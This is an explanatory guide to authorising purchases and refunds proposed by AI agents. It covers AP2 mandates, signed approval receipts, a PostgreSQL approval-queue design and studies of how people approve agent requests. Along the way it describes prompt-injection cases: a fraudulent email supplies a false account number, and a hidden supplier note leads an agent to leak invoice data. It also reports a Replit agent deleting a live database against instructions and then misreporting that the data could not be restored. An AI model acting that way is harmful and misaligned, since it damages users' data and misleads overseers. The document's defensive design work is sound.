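The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open set of rules for purchases by agents. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, are continuing to develop it. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

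AP2 calls its signed approval records *mandates*. The *checkout mandate* covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the money. These include the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the user's payment details. Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's offer, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different purchase.

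When the user is present, a purchase goes through these steps, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs an offer listing the items and the price.
2. The agent writes the contents of both mandates and sends them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that the user and the companies involved trust to obtain consent.
3. The trusted surface displays the contents. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
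4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart, and the companies return signed receipts.

The agent's output in step 2 is only a proposal. If the agent adds a second pair of shoes after the user has signed, the new offer has a different hash and the merchant has to refuse the order. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, prohibits language models in the trusted surface and requires ordinary code to do every check, even at a merchant that uses an agent to talk to customers.

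AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements for producing the signature in step 3. In one, the user has a digital credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts, and the trusted surface signs with the key for that credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but the merchant has to rely on the company's claim that the user agreed. The company must make sure that its agent can't reach the signing key or use it without the trusted surface.

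### Limits signed in advance

Some purchases can't wait for the user, such as AP2's example of buying shoes when the price drops below $100. For these, the trusted surface shows the user a set of limits to review, then signs them as *open* mandates. These mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its own key and presents both the open and closed mandates.

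In AP2's sample data, the open mandates allow one pair of limited-edition gold trainers from one merchant for at most $200, and they expire after an hour. The agent finds the trainers for $199 and signs for them. Each company can then check part of the purchase:

| Company | What it can check |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The limits allow this merchant and these items, and the agent's mandate matches the merchant's current offer |
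| Credential provider | The amount, payee and payment method are within the limits |
| Payment processor | The payment is for this particular purchase |

If the price had been $210, the credential provider would have had to refuse. The $200 limit is in the payment mandate, which AP2 doesn't send to the merchant. This presumably keeps the merchant from learning the limit and raising its price to $200, unless the merchant also processes its own payments.

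Other limits can restrict the dates, the total budget and how often the agent may buy. A company that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet, so the check fails. The company can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase. The specification doesn't appear to make any particular limit compulsory. A mandate that names a merchant but sets no maximum price would apparently be valid.

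The protection against using a permission twice is also weaker than the rest. For example, an agent could sign for two $199 orders under the same $200 mandate, each within the limit but costing $398 together. AP2 forbids the agent's software from signing again until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The credential provider may reject overlapping orders, but doesn't have to. Because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, it would be safer if it required the credential provider to enforce this rule. AP2 partly addresses the problem by keeping the agent's signing key where the model can't access it, in ordinary code that checks each purchase before signing.

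### When the model chooses the purchase

The two modes use similar signatures, but the user decides different things.

| Approval | What the person fixes | What the model can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic linking, single transfer | The amount and the payee | Details outside the code, such as an order number |
| AP2, user present | One offer and how to pay for it | Whether to submit it |
| AP2, user absent | Limits | Any purchase within them |

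An open mandate is a standing permission, like Pontoon's pretranslation. The companies can confirm that the $199 trainers are within the user's limits, but the user has never approved that particular purchase. This is sensible for a specific item at a known shop, but it gives the model much more freedom when the limits describe only part of what the user wants.

AP2's documentation also gives the example of buying two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but none of the standard limits covers distance from the stage. Unless the user can list acceptable tickets in advance, the agent has to judge what counts as close. The limits cap the user's loss, but two poor seats for $1,000 could still pass every check.

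A standing permission is also hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, because a €200 maximum isn't an exact amount. A European bank would presumably need an exemption or a new confirmation of the final price.

The card industry hasn't settled on a way to share these permissions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has published a draft framework for those made by agents and asked for comments. Until companies agree on a format, a bank may be unable to read a correctly signed mandate.

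### EP Authorization Receipts

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a stricter design in which a named approver signs each action. "EP" stands for EMILIA Protocol, which is also the name of Schrock's company. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that Schrock submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has not adopted it as a standard. The August 2026 version expires on 10 February 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

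In the draft's example, an agent proposes a $2.4 million wire transfer, and the company's rules require two approvals. The approval service prepares a document for each approver containing a hash of the transfer, the version of the rules, the system that will check the approval, a random number and an expiry time 15 minutes later. Each approver's device shows the transfer and signs the document with a key that only the approver controls, so neither the agent nor the company running the approval service can forge the signature. The agent that proposed the transfer can't be one of its approvers.

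The approvers' documents also share a random identifier for this attempt. Without it, somebody could combine one approver's signature from an abandoned attempt with the other's signature from a later one, even though the two had never approved the same attempt.

The executor should check the signatures itself and mark the approval as used in a single step, so that two simultaneous requests can't both find it unused. This requires an online record. An auditor can verify a saved receipt years later without a network connection, but the receipt alone can't show that no other program used the same approval. If the shop ran two payment programs with separate records, both could pay the same refund using one approval.

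The draft treats changes to the rules more strictly than the guarded commit does. An approval signed under version 12 of the rules doesn't satisfy a check under version 13, so it lapses when the rules change, provided the executor checks against the latest version.

The agent can give a reason for its request in up to 280 characters, such as "Exceeds my single-action limit; new beneficiary." This helps the approver, who should look closely at a new recipient. But a model misled by a fraudulent email could use the same space to reassure the approver. Anthropic keeps the agent's own prose away from Claude Code's classifier to avoid this kind of influence. Schrock's design includes the reason in what the approver signs, so an investigator can at least see later what reason the agent gave.

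### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed particular content. Schrock lists comprehension, legality and safety among the things that checking a receipt doesn't establish.

A person can sign an approval without reading it. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. If they had signed with secure keys, nearly all of those signatures would presumably have been valid. AP2 requires the agent to restate what it expects to buy before the user leaves. This may catch a misunderstanding, but only if the user pays attention.

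The screen may also show something different from what the user signs. In one AP2 example, the agent's request includes confirmation-screen text describing a rabbit for $150, and this text is separate from the mandates. The specification makes the trusted surface responsible for displaying the mandates' contents, but a badly written wallet that displayed only the supplied text could show $150 while the user signed for $1,500. Article 5 of the EU regulation requires banks to protect the displayed information from tampering. Schrock's draft requires the approver's device to build its display from the exact action being signed.

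Schrock's example shows how difficult that can be. To protect sensitive information, the stored action includes the recipient's account number only as a hash. An approver can't recognise an account from a hash, so the device would have to obtain the number separately and confirm that it matches the hash. The draft also has an optional check that links the signature to a record of what the device was meant to display, but this can't prove that the right words appeared on the screen or that nobody had tampered with the device.

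The agent might also be able to sign for the clerk if the private key is on the laptop where the agent runs commands and the laptop doesn't ask for a fingerprint each time. A thief with the clerk's phone and passcode might be able to sign too. The signature can't show who was holding the device. In Schrock's design, a directory records which person each key belongs to, so the evidence is only as reliable as the directory. An auditor who checks a receipt offline won't find out that the company has since revoked the key.

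### Confirmation on a separate device

A second device can address both the display and the key problems. The agent prepares the refund on the clerk's laptop, and the bank sends the amount and account directly to the clerk's phone. The clerk reads them there and signs with a key stored in the phone. An agent that controls the laptop can change its display, but it can't change the phone's display or use the phone's key. To get a false payment through unnoticed, an attacker would have to control both devices or persuade the clerk to approve it.

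An attacker may find it easier to trick the clerk into approving the wrong payment. Suppose the email with Mr Lee's new account number, from the memory firewall example, is a fraud, and the model puts that number in the refund. The phone correctly shows €60 to the account ending in 4417. If the clerk has read the same email, the account number looks right, and the clerk signs. The bank then pays the wrong person with a genuine approval, and the signature helps to prove that the clerk agreed. To catch the fraud, the clerk has to confirm the account number with Mr Lee through a phone number or address that the shop already had.

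None of these designs requires a second device. The European Commission regulation allows a single phone or computer if the provider uses separate secure environments within it and checks for tampering. AP2 accepts a standalone wallet or a card issuer's app as the trusted surface, but also a fixed part of the shopping agent's own app. These options are more convenient, but they rely more on one device or one company's software.

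Convenience matters because confirming 200 refunds at 20 seconds each takes about 67 minutes, and a clerk with a queue of customers would soon stop reading the screen. Approvals can also expire too soon. With the 15-minute expiry in Schrock's example, an afternoon approval would lapse long before the shop's nightly payment run. The shop would have to pay each refund straight away or allow a longer window, during which the facts behind the approval could change.

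The EU regulation reduces the burden by exempting some payments. A bank may skip the check for a remote payment of up to €30 if the payer's exempt payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. It may also skip the check for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, payments it rates as low-risk, and payments through some dedicated business systems.

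Another exemption covers payees that the account holder has put on a trusted list. The account holder must pass the full check to add someone to the list, but the exemption has no maximum amount. If the Dublin branch adds Mr Lee, the bank may let a €600 refund through without a code, although it must still monitor payments for fraud. A shop worried about row B would do better to leave its customers off the list and use the second device only for large refunds and new account numbers.

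## A shared queue rebuilt so that only approved actions run

The shop's four refunds are still in one table. A clerk wrote and approved row A (£40). The model wrote the other three. A clerk approved row B (£60), nobody has looked at row C (£300), and a clerk rejected row D (£500). A programmer can repair the table in stages. Each stage removes more of the faults but takes more work to build and run.

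### Four ways to arrange the table

The simplest repair keeps the single table. The programmer makes "pending" the default in the status column, forbids blanks, and has the payment program select only rows marked "approved". Tonight's run then pays the correct £100. But the check is in the payment program, so anyone who later writes a second program, perhaps for refunds by gift card, has to remember to include it there too. Row B's amount can also still change from £60 to £600 without the row losing its approval.

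A *view* is a saved query that programs can read as if it were a table. The programmer can create a view of approved refunds and let the payment program read the view but not the underlying table. Then forgetting the check in the payment program does no harm, because the program can't read rows C and D. PostgreSQL, a widely used free database, can also filter rows in the table, although administrators always bypass that filter and the table's owner normally does. Neither method protects row B, because the program would still read its new amount.

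With separate tables, the model adds proposals to the first. When a clerk approves a proposal, its account and amount are copied into a new row in the second, which is the only one the payment program reads. Later changes to the proposal don't affect the copy. A *trigger*, a small routine that the database runs whenever a row changes, could protect a single table in a similar way by resetting the decision to "pending". But the trigger has to list every column whose changes should reset the decision, and a programmer who later adds a column may forget to update the list.

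The most thorough arrangement uses separate services for proposals, approvals and payments, each with its own database and passwords. Only the payment service has the bank key. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a similar separation, in which the approval application holds the credentials for resuming a paused task and reviewers work only through that application.

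| Does the design remove this fault? | Status column | Filtered view | Separate tables | Separate services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executor doesn't check for approval | Only if every program includes the check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A missing value counts as approval | Yes, with a "pending" default | Yes, with a "pending" default | Yes | Yes |
| The model can write the approval | Only with column permissions | Only with column permissions | Yes, with table permissions | Yes, if the model has no password for the approval service |
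| The action changes after approval | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the approval service keeps its own copy |
| A copy or summary loses the label | No | No | Only for programs that must use the approved table | Yes for payments, because no other program has the bank key |
| **Cost** | A few lines of code | A view and a second database account | Copied data and a move of the old rows | More systems to run, which can disagree when the network fails |

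Separate tables are probably enough for the shop, as long as only the payment program has the bank key. Separate services make more sense if the model's process has administrator access to the database, or if several departments' programs make payments.

A setting that accepts proposals automatically can undo either design. IT Lackey's *The Proposal Queue Safety Net* describes a small tool that keeps agents' suggested notes out of the live collection until someone accepts them. The tool also has an option, off by default, to accept any suggestion with a high enough confidence score. The process that wrote the suggestion sets that score, so turning the option on in effect lets an agent approve its own work.

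### The tables and their permissions

This schema uses separate tables and stores amounts in pence.

```sql
CREATE TABLE proposals (
  id            bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  customer      text   NOT NULL,
  account       text   NOT NULL,
  amount_pence  bigint NOT NULL CHECK (amount_pence > 0),
  reason        text,
  proposed_by   text   NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
  decision      text   NOT NULL DEFAULT 'pending'
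                CHECK (decision IN ('pending', 'approved', 'rejected'))
);

CREATE TABLE approved_actions (
  id            bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  proposal_id   bigint NOT NULL UNIQUE REFERENCES proposals,
  customer      text   NOT NULL,
  account       text   NOT NULL,
  amount_pence  bigint NOT NULL,
  approved_by   text   NOT NULL,
  rules_version int    NOT NULL,
  expires_at    timestamptz NOT NULL,
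  state         text   NOT NULL DEFAULT 'issued'
                CHECK (state IN ('issued', 'claimed', 'paid',
                                 'withdrawn', 'expired'))
);
```

The model, the clerks' approval screen and the payment program each get their own database account, with these permissions:

```sql
GRANT INSERT (customer, account, amount_pence, reason)
   ON proposals TO model_writer;

GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (decision)
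   ON proposals TO approval_screen;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE (state)
   ON approved_actions TO approval_screen;

GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (state)
   ON approved_actions TO executor;
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, an account that may insert only certain columns can't set the others, which take their default values. Every row the model adds is therefore "pending", and the database itself records which account added it. The model can't change existing rows, so it has to submit a revised estimate as a new proposal. The payment program can't read proposals. It can change an approved action's state, but not its account or amount.

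A programmer can easily weaken these permissions by accident. PostgreSQL's *GRANT* warns that revoking permission for one column has no effect on an account that has it for the whole table. If the programmer lets the model insert whole rows and then revokes its permission for the `decision` column, the model can still write "approved". An account can also gain permissions by joining a group. And by default, any account may call a function stored in the database, so until the programmer revokes that access, the model can call a stored `approve()` function that runs with its owner's rights.

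None of this restrains an administrator's account, so the model's process must never use one. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes an agent on the Replit coding platform in July 2025. Its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything, but one credential gave it access to both the test and the live database. It erased live records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then wrongly said nobody could restore them.

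### Turning a proposal into an approved action

When a clerk clicks "approve", the approval screen runs these steps as one *transaction*, which means that the database saves all of the changes or none of them:

```
approve(id, shown_account, shown_amount, clerk):
    begin transaction
        p = UPDATE proposals
               SET decision = 'approved'
             WHERE id = :id
               AND decision = 'pending'
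               AND account = :shown_account
               AND amount_pence = :shown_amount
            RETURNING *
        if p is empty:
            cancel, and ask the clerk to look again
        INSERT INTO approved_actions
            p.id, p.customer, p.account, p.amount_pence,
            clerk, current rules version, expiry time
    commit
```

The update compares the stored account and amount with what the clerk's screen displayed. If an administrator changed the £60 to £600 while the clerk was reading, the update finds no matching row and the approval fails. Otherwise, the transaction creates a new record with its own copy of the details. If the content is too large to copy conveniently, as code can be, the record can store a hash of it instead. An administrator could still edit the copy, but a signature from the clerk's own device would expose the change.

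Two clerks might approve the same proposal at the same moment. *HITL Lifecycle*, the design notes of a small business-software project, describes a bug that let two approvers each queue the same change, because the approval code added the change to the outgoing queue before marking the proposal as approved. The project fixed this by marking the proposal first, in a single update that succeeds only if the proposal is still pending. The shop's version does the same, and its `UNIQUE` rule also prevents a second approved action for one proposal.

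### Two workers and one refund

The same problem can occur when the shop pays. Suppose the shop runs two copies of the payment program on a busy night. Both look for the next refund and find row A, because an ordinary read doesn't lock a row, as PgQueuer's *Row Locking & FOR UPDATE SKIP LOCKED* explains. If both pay it, the customer gets £80. This is a common mistake. An older post from the database firm 2ndQuadrant says most of the PostgreSQL work queues its author had seen were faulty, some because they gave the same job to several workers.

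Each worker should therefore claim a refund before paying it:

```
claim(id):
    UPDATE approved_actions
       SET state = 'claimed'
     WHERE id = :id
       AND state = 'issued'
       AND expires_at > now()
       AND rules_version = :current_rules
    RETURNING id, customer, account, amount_pence

if claim returns a row:
    send the payment, using the row's id as its reference
    change the state from 'claimed' to 'paid'
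otherwise:
    pay nothing
```

If two workers try to claim row A together, the database makes the second wait until the first has finished. It then rechecks the second worker's conditions against the updated row, according to PostgreSQL. Because the state is now "claimed", the second worker gets nothing back and pays nothing. With many workers, the programmer can save time by adding `SKIP LOCKED` to the search for the next refund, so that workers skip rows that others are already handling. The conditional update is still needed to prevent double payment.

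A crash between the claim and the bank's reply leaves a refund "claimed", and the payment may or may not have gone through, so the worker mustn't simply change it back to "issued". If the bank recognises repeated references, the worker can safely resend the request with the same reference. Otherwise, somebody has to check the bank statement. A trigger should also block any change from "paid" back to "issued", since the payment program's permissions would otherwise allow it.

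### When a proposal gains the right to run

The shop's approval depends on one clerk's decision, but a larger company may need several things to be true before it pays. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, set out general conditions. An action may run only if:

1. it is one specific action with every detail filled in;
2. it stays within what an authorised person originally asked for;
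3. the company's basic rules permit it;
4. its day-to-day rules permit it as well;
5. every piece of evidence that either set of rules requires is valid.

The day-to-day rules can add restrictions but can't relax the basic ones. If the shop's owner caps refunds at £500, a branch manager can lower the cap to £200 but can't raise it to £800. In the paper's notation, *K* stands for the basic rules, *P* for the day-to-day rules and ∅ for having no day-to-day rules:

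Allow(*K*, *P*) ⊆ Allow(*K*, ∅)

The actions allowed under both sets are always a subset of those allowed under the basic rules alone.

In the paper's example, a company's treasury asks for a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency, to an approved recipient called Alice. The agent proposes 7,500, which is within both the 10,000 limit in the basic rules and the 9,000 limit in the day-to-day rules. The transfer also requires three pieces of evidence: that Alice is on the list of permitted recipients, that the account has enough money, and that enough people have approved the transfer. If the agent changes the recipient to Bob, the system needs a new decision.

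The design then separates three things that people often call "approval". A *contract* records the decision and its conditions. An *execution grant* gives the right to carry out that action once. *Redemption* means checking the conditions again and then using that right. A grant starts as "issued", ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and can never return to "issued". In the shop's table, the fixed columns serve as the contract, the `state` column tracks the grant, and the claim is the start of redemption.

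The design requires the final check, the change of state and the action itself to happen as one indivisible step. The shop can't follow this exactly because the bank can't take part in the shop's database transaction, so the shop needs the payment reference.

The design also seems too strict for a shop in cancelling a grant if any recorded circumstance changes. In the transfer example, those circumstances include the account's exact balance. If the shop recorded the balance too, paying row A would change it and cancel the approval for row B. The shop would do better to record only facts that affect the particular refund, such as whether the card company has already reversed the charge. The payment program would then need to recheck those facts before claiming.

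Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who work at a security company in Chengdu, tested a small program for transfers. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, they sent a request to use a grant at the same time as a request to revoke it, and no action followed a successful revocation. The program kept its grants in memory and moved no real money, so the results support the logic but don't show how it would perform in a working payment system.

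### Expiry and withdrawal

An approval should expire if the shop doesn't use it in time. The shop pays refunds overnight, so it might set every approval to expire at six the next morning. The claim itself checks the time, so a refund whose approval has expired can't go out even if the program that tidies up old rows has failed. To pay it, someone has to submit a new proposal.

When a clerk tries to withdraw an approval, the screen changes the state from "issued" to "withdrawn", but only if it is still "issued". The withdrawal and the payment program's claim both try to update the same row, and only the first succeeds. If the claim comes first, the screen has to show that it is too late to withdraw, so that the clerk can ring the bank. Without that message, an update that matched no rows would look much like a successful withdrawal.

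The queue also needs a rule for proposals that nobody has answered. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines programs that run agents, recommends that stopping the agent should withdraw every open request, so that a late "yes" has no effect. The program should also tell the model that nobody refused. In one case the paper describes, a program answered an open request with "cancel" while shutting down, and after the restart this looked like a person's refusal. In the shop, an unanswered proposal can therefore stay pending, or the programmer can add a separate "lapsed" value, but it should not become "approved" or "rejected".

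### Old rows without labels

The old table probably contains rows from before the decision column existed. A programmer moving them to the new tables has to give each one a status, and "approved" is tempting because it keeps everything running. Pontoon's sync similarly marked imported, unreviewed translations as approved.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between missing, unknown, expired and contradictory evidence, and count none of it as valid. Following that rule, the shop should start by comparing the old rows with its bank statements. Refunds it has already paid go into an archive the payment program can't read. Everything else becomes a pending proposal, with "unknown" as its author if the shop can't tell who wrote it. No script should add anything to `approved_actions`.

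The comparison with the bank has to come first. Otherwise, a clerk might approve an old row without knowing that the shop had already paid it, and the new system would correctly carry out the approved action and pay the customer twice.

Unpaid rows from before the model had access are worth checking, even though only clerks could add rows then and every row was a refund to pay, authorised under the old procedure. The nightly program would have paid nearly all of them at the time, so any that remain unpaid are unusual.

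### The four refunds in the new tables

| Refund | In `proposals` | In `approved_actions` | Paid tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, £40 | Approved | £40 | £40 |
| B, £60 | Approved | £60 | £60 |
| B, revised to £600 | New proposal, pending | Nothing | £0 |
| C, £300 | Pending | Nothing | £0 |
| D, £500 | Rejected | Nothing | £0 |

The shop pays £100, as it should. If an administrator had changed the original proposal to £600 after the clerk approved it, the shop would still pay £60, because the payment program reads only the copy.

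If the clerk approves the revised £600 refund tomorrow, after the £60 has gone out, the customer will receive £660. The screen should therefore show the two proposals together, so that the clerk can withdraw the £60 before it is sent or approve only the difference.

Row A's author and approver are still the same person. The shop can require two people by having the approval screen reject any approval from the person who proposed the refund. For the model's proposals, the shop would also need to record which clerk asked the model for the refund.

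### Tests to run after every change

A future programmer may break the design while fixing something else, for example by giving the model's account full access to both tables to get rid of an error message. The tests should therefore run automatically, against a fake bank that records the payments it receives.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| As the model, try to set a decision or add an approved action | The database refuses both |
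| As the payment program, try to read proposals or change an approved amount | The database refuses both |
| Put identical refunds through, approving one and rejecting the other | The bank receives only the approved one |
| Add a proposal and leave it unanswered overnight | No payment |
| Change the amount while the clerk's screen is open | The approval fails |
| Change the proposal after approval | The bank receives the original amount |
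| Have two clerks approve one proposal together | One approved action |
| Have 32 workers claim one refund together | One payment |
| Withdraw a refund while a worker claims it, many times over | No payment after a successful withdrawal |
| Let an approval expire, or change the rules version | No payment |
| Stop the payment program just after it contacts the bank, then restart it | One payment |
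| Import an old row with no decision | A pending proposal |

The paired test in the third row is the easiest to run by hand. The tests with simultaneous requests need to be run many times, because a faulty program may give the right answer if the requests happen to arrive a moment apart.

### How often people accept an agent's requests

All these tests could pass even if a clerk approves refunds without understanding them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high rate isn't proof of carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests they read some things critically. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic published these figures to support its decision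 to replace most requests with an automatic check.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions this way more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear about more problems. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers, who were reporting their own habits, may well have made them sound better than they are.

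Reviewers also seem to approve more readily with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved over the same period.

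Careful reading doesn't help when the request doesn't describe what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and people's files. The approval step contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

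AWS advises against sending every action to a person, because reviewers then approve by reflex. It recommends sorting actions by risk with fixed rules, since a model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be manipulated into rating a dangerous action as safe. The shop might pay refunds under £10 automatically, leaving the clerks more time for row C.

Such a threshold also needs a limit on the total. In tests reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces always got around the approval step unless there was an overall limit, which prevented it every time. The shop could cap automatic refunds at £20 per customer per week. Two workers paying different refunds to the same customer might both read the total before either had added to it, so the program should lock the customer's record while it checks.

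### Approved steps that add up to something forbidden

Actions can also combine in ways that no spending limit would catch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice details into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks normal. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

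The researchers tested four approval screens. The simplest showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether this broke the user's rule.

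Eighty volunteers took part, 20 for each screen. Each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

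Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The added benefit of showing the combined effect instead of the full log is much less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, the researchers estimated that this change reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

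Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse at work, where unsafe requests are rarer and reviewers have less reason to expect one.

Hossain and colleagues also let the program that traces these connections block actions by itself. In 240 runs with hostile instructions, two small models carried out 110 unsafe actions without the block and 13 with it. The block also stopped some legitimate work, and completed safe tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. The program missed more violations when its record of the agent's actions was incomplete, and the record is likely to be incomplete in a company where files pass through several systems.

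For the shop, the risky combination might be an otherwise ordinary refund and a new account number taken from an email. A screen that shows only "£60 to Mr Lee" hides where the account number came from. A better screen would add that the number came from an email this morning and that nobody has confirmed it with Mr Lee. The schema has no column for the account number's source, so the programmer would have to add one, and the platform would have to fill it in without relying on the model.
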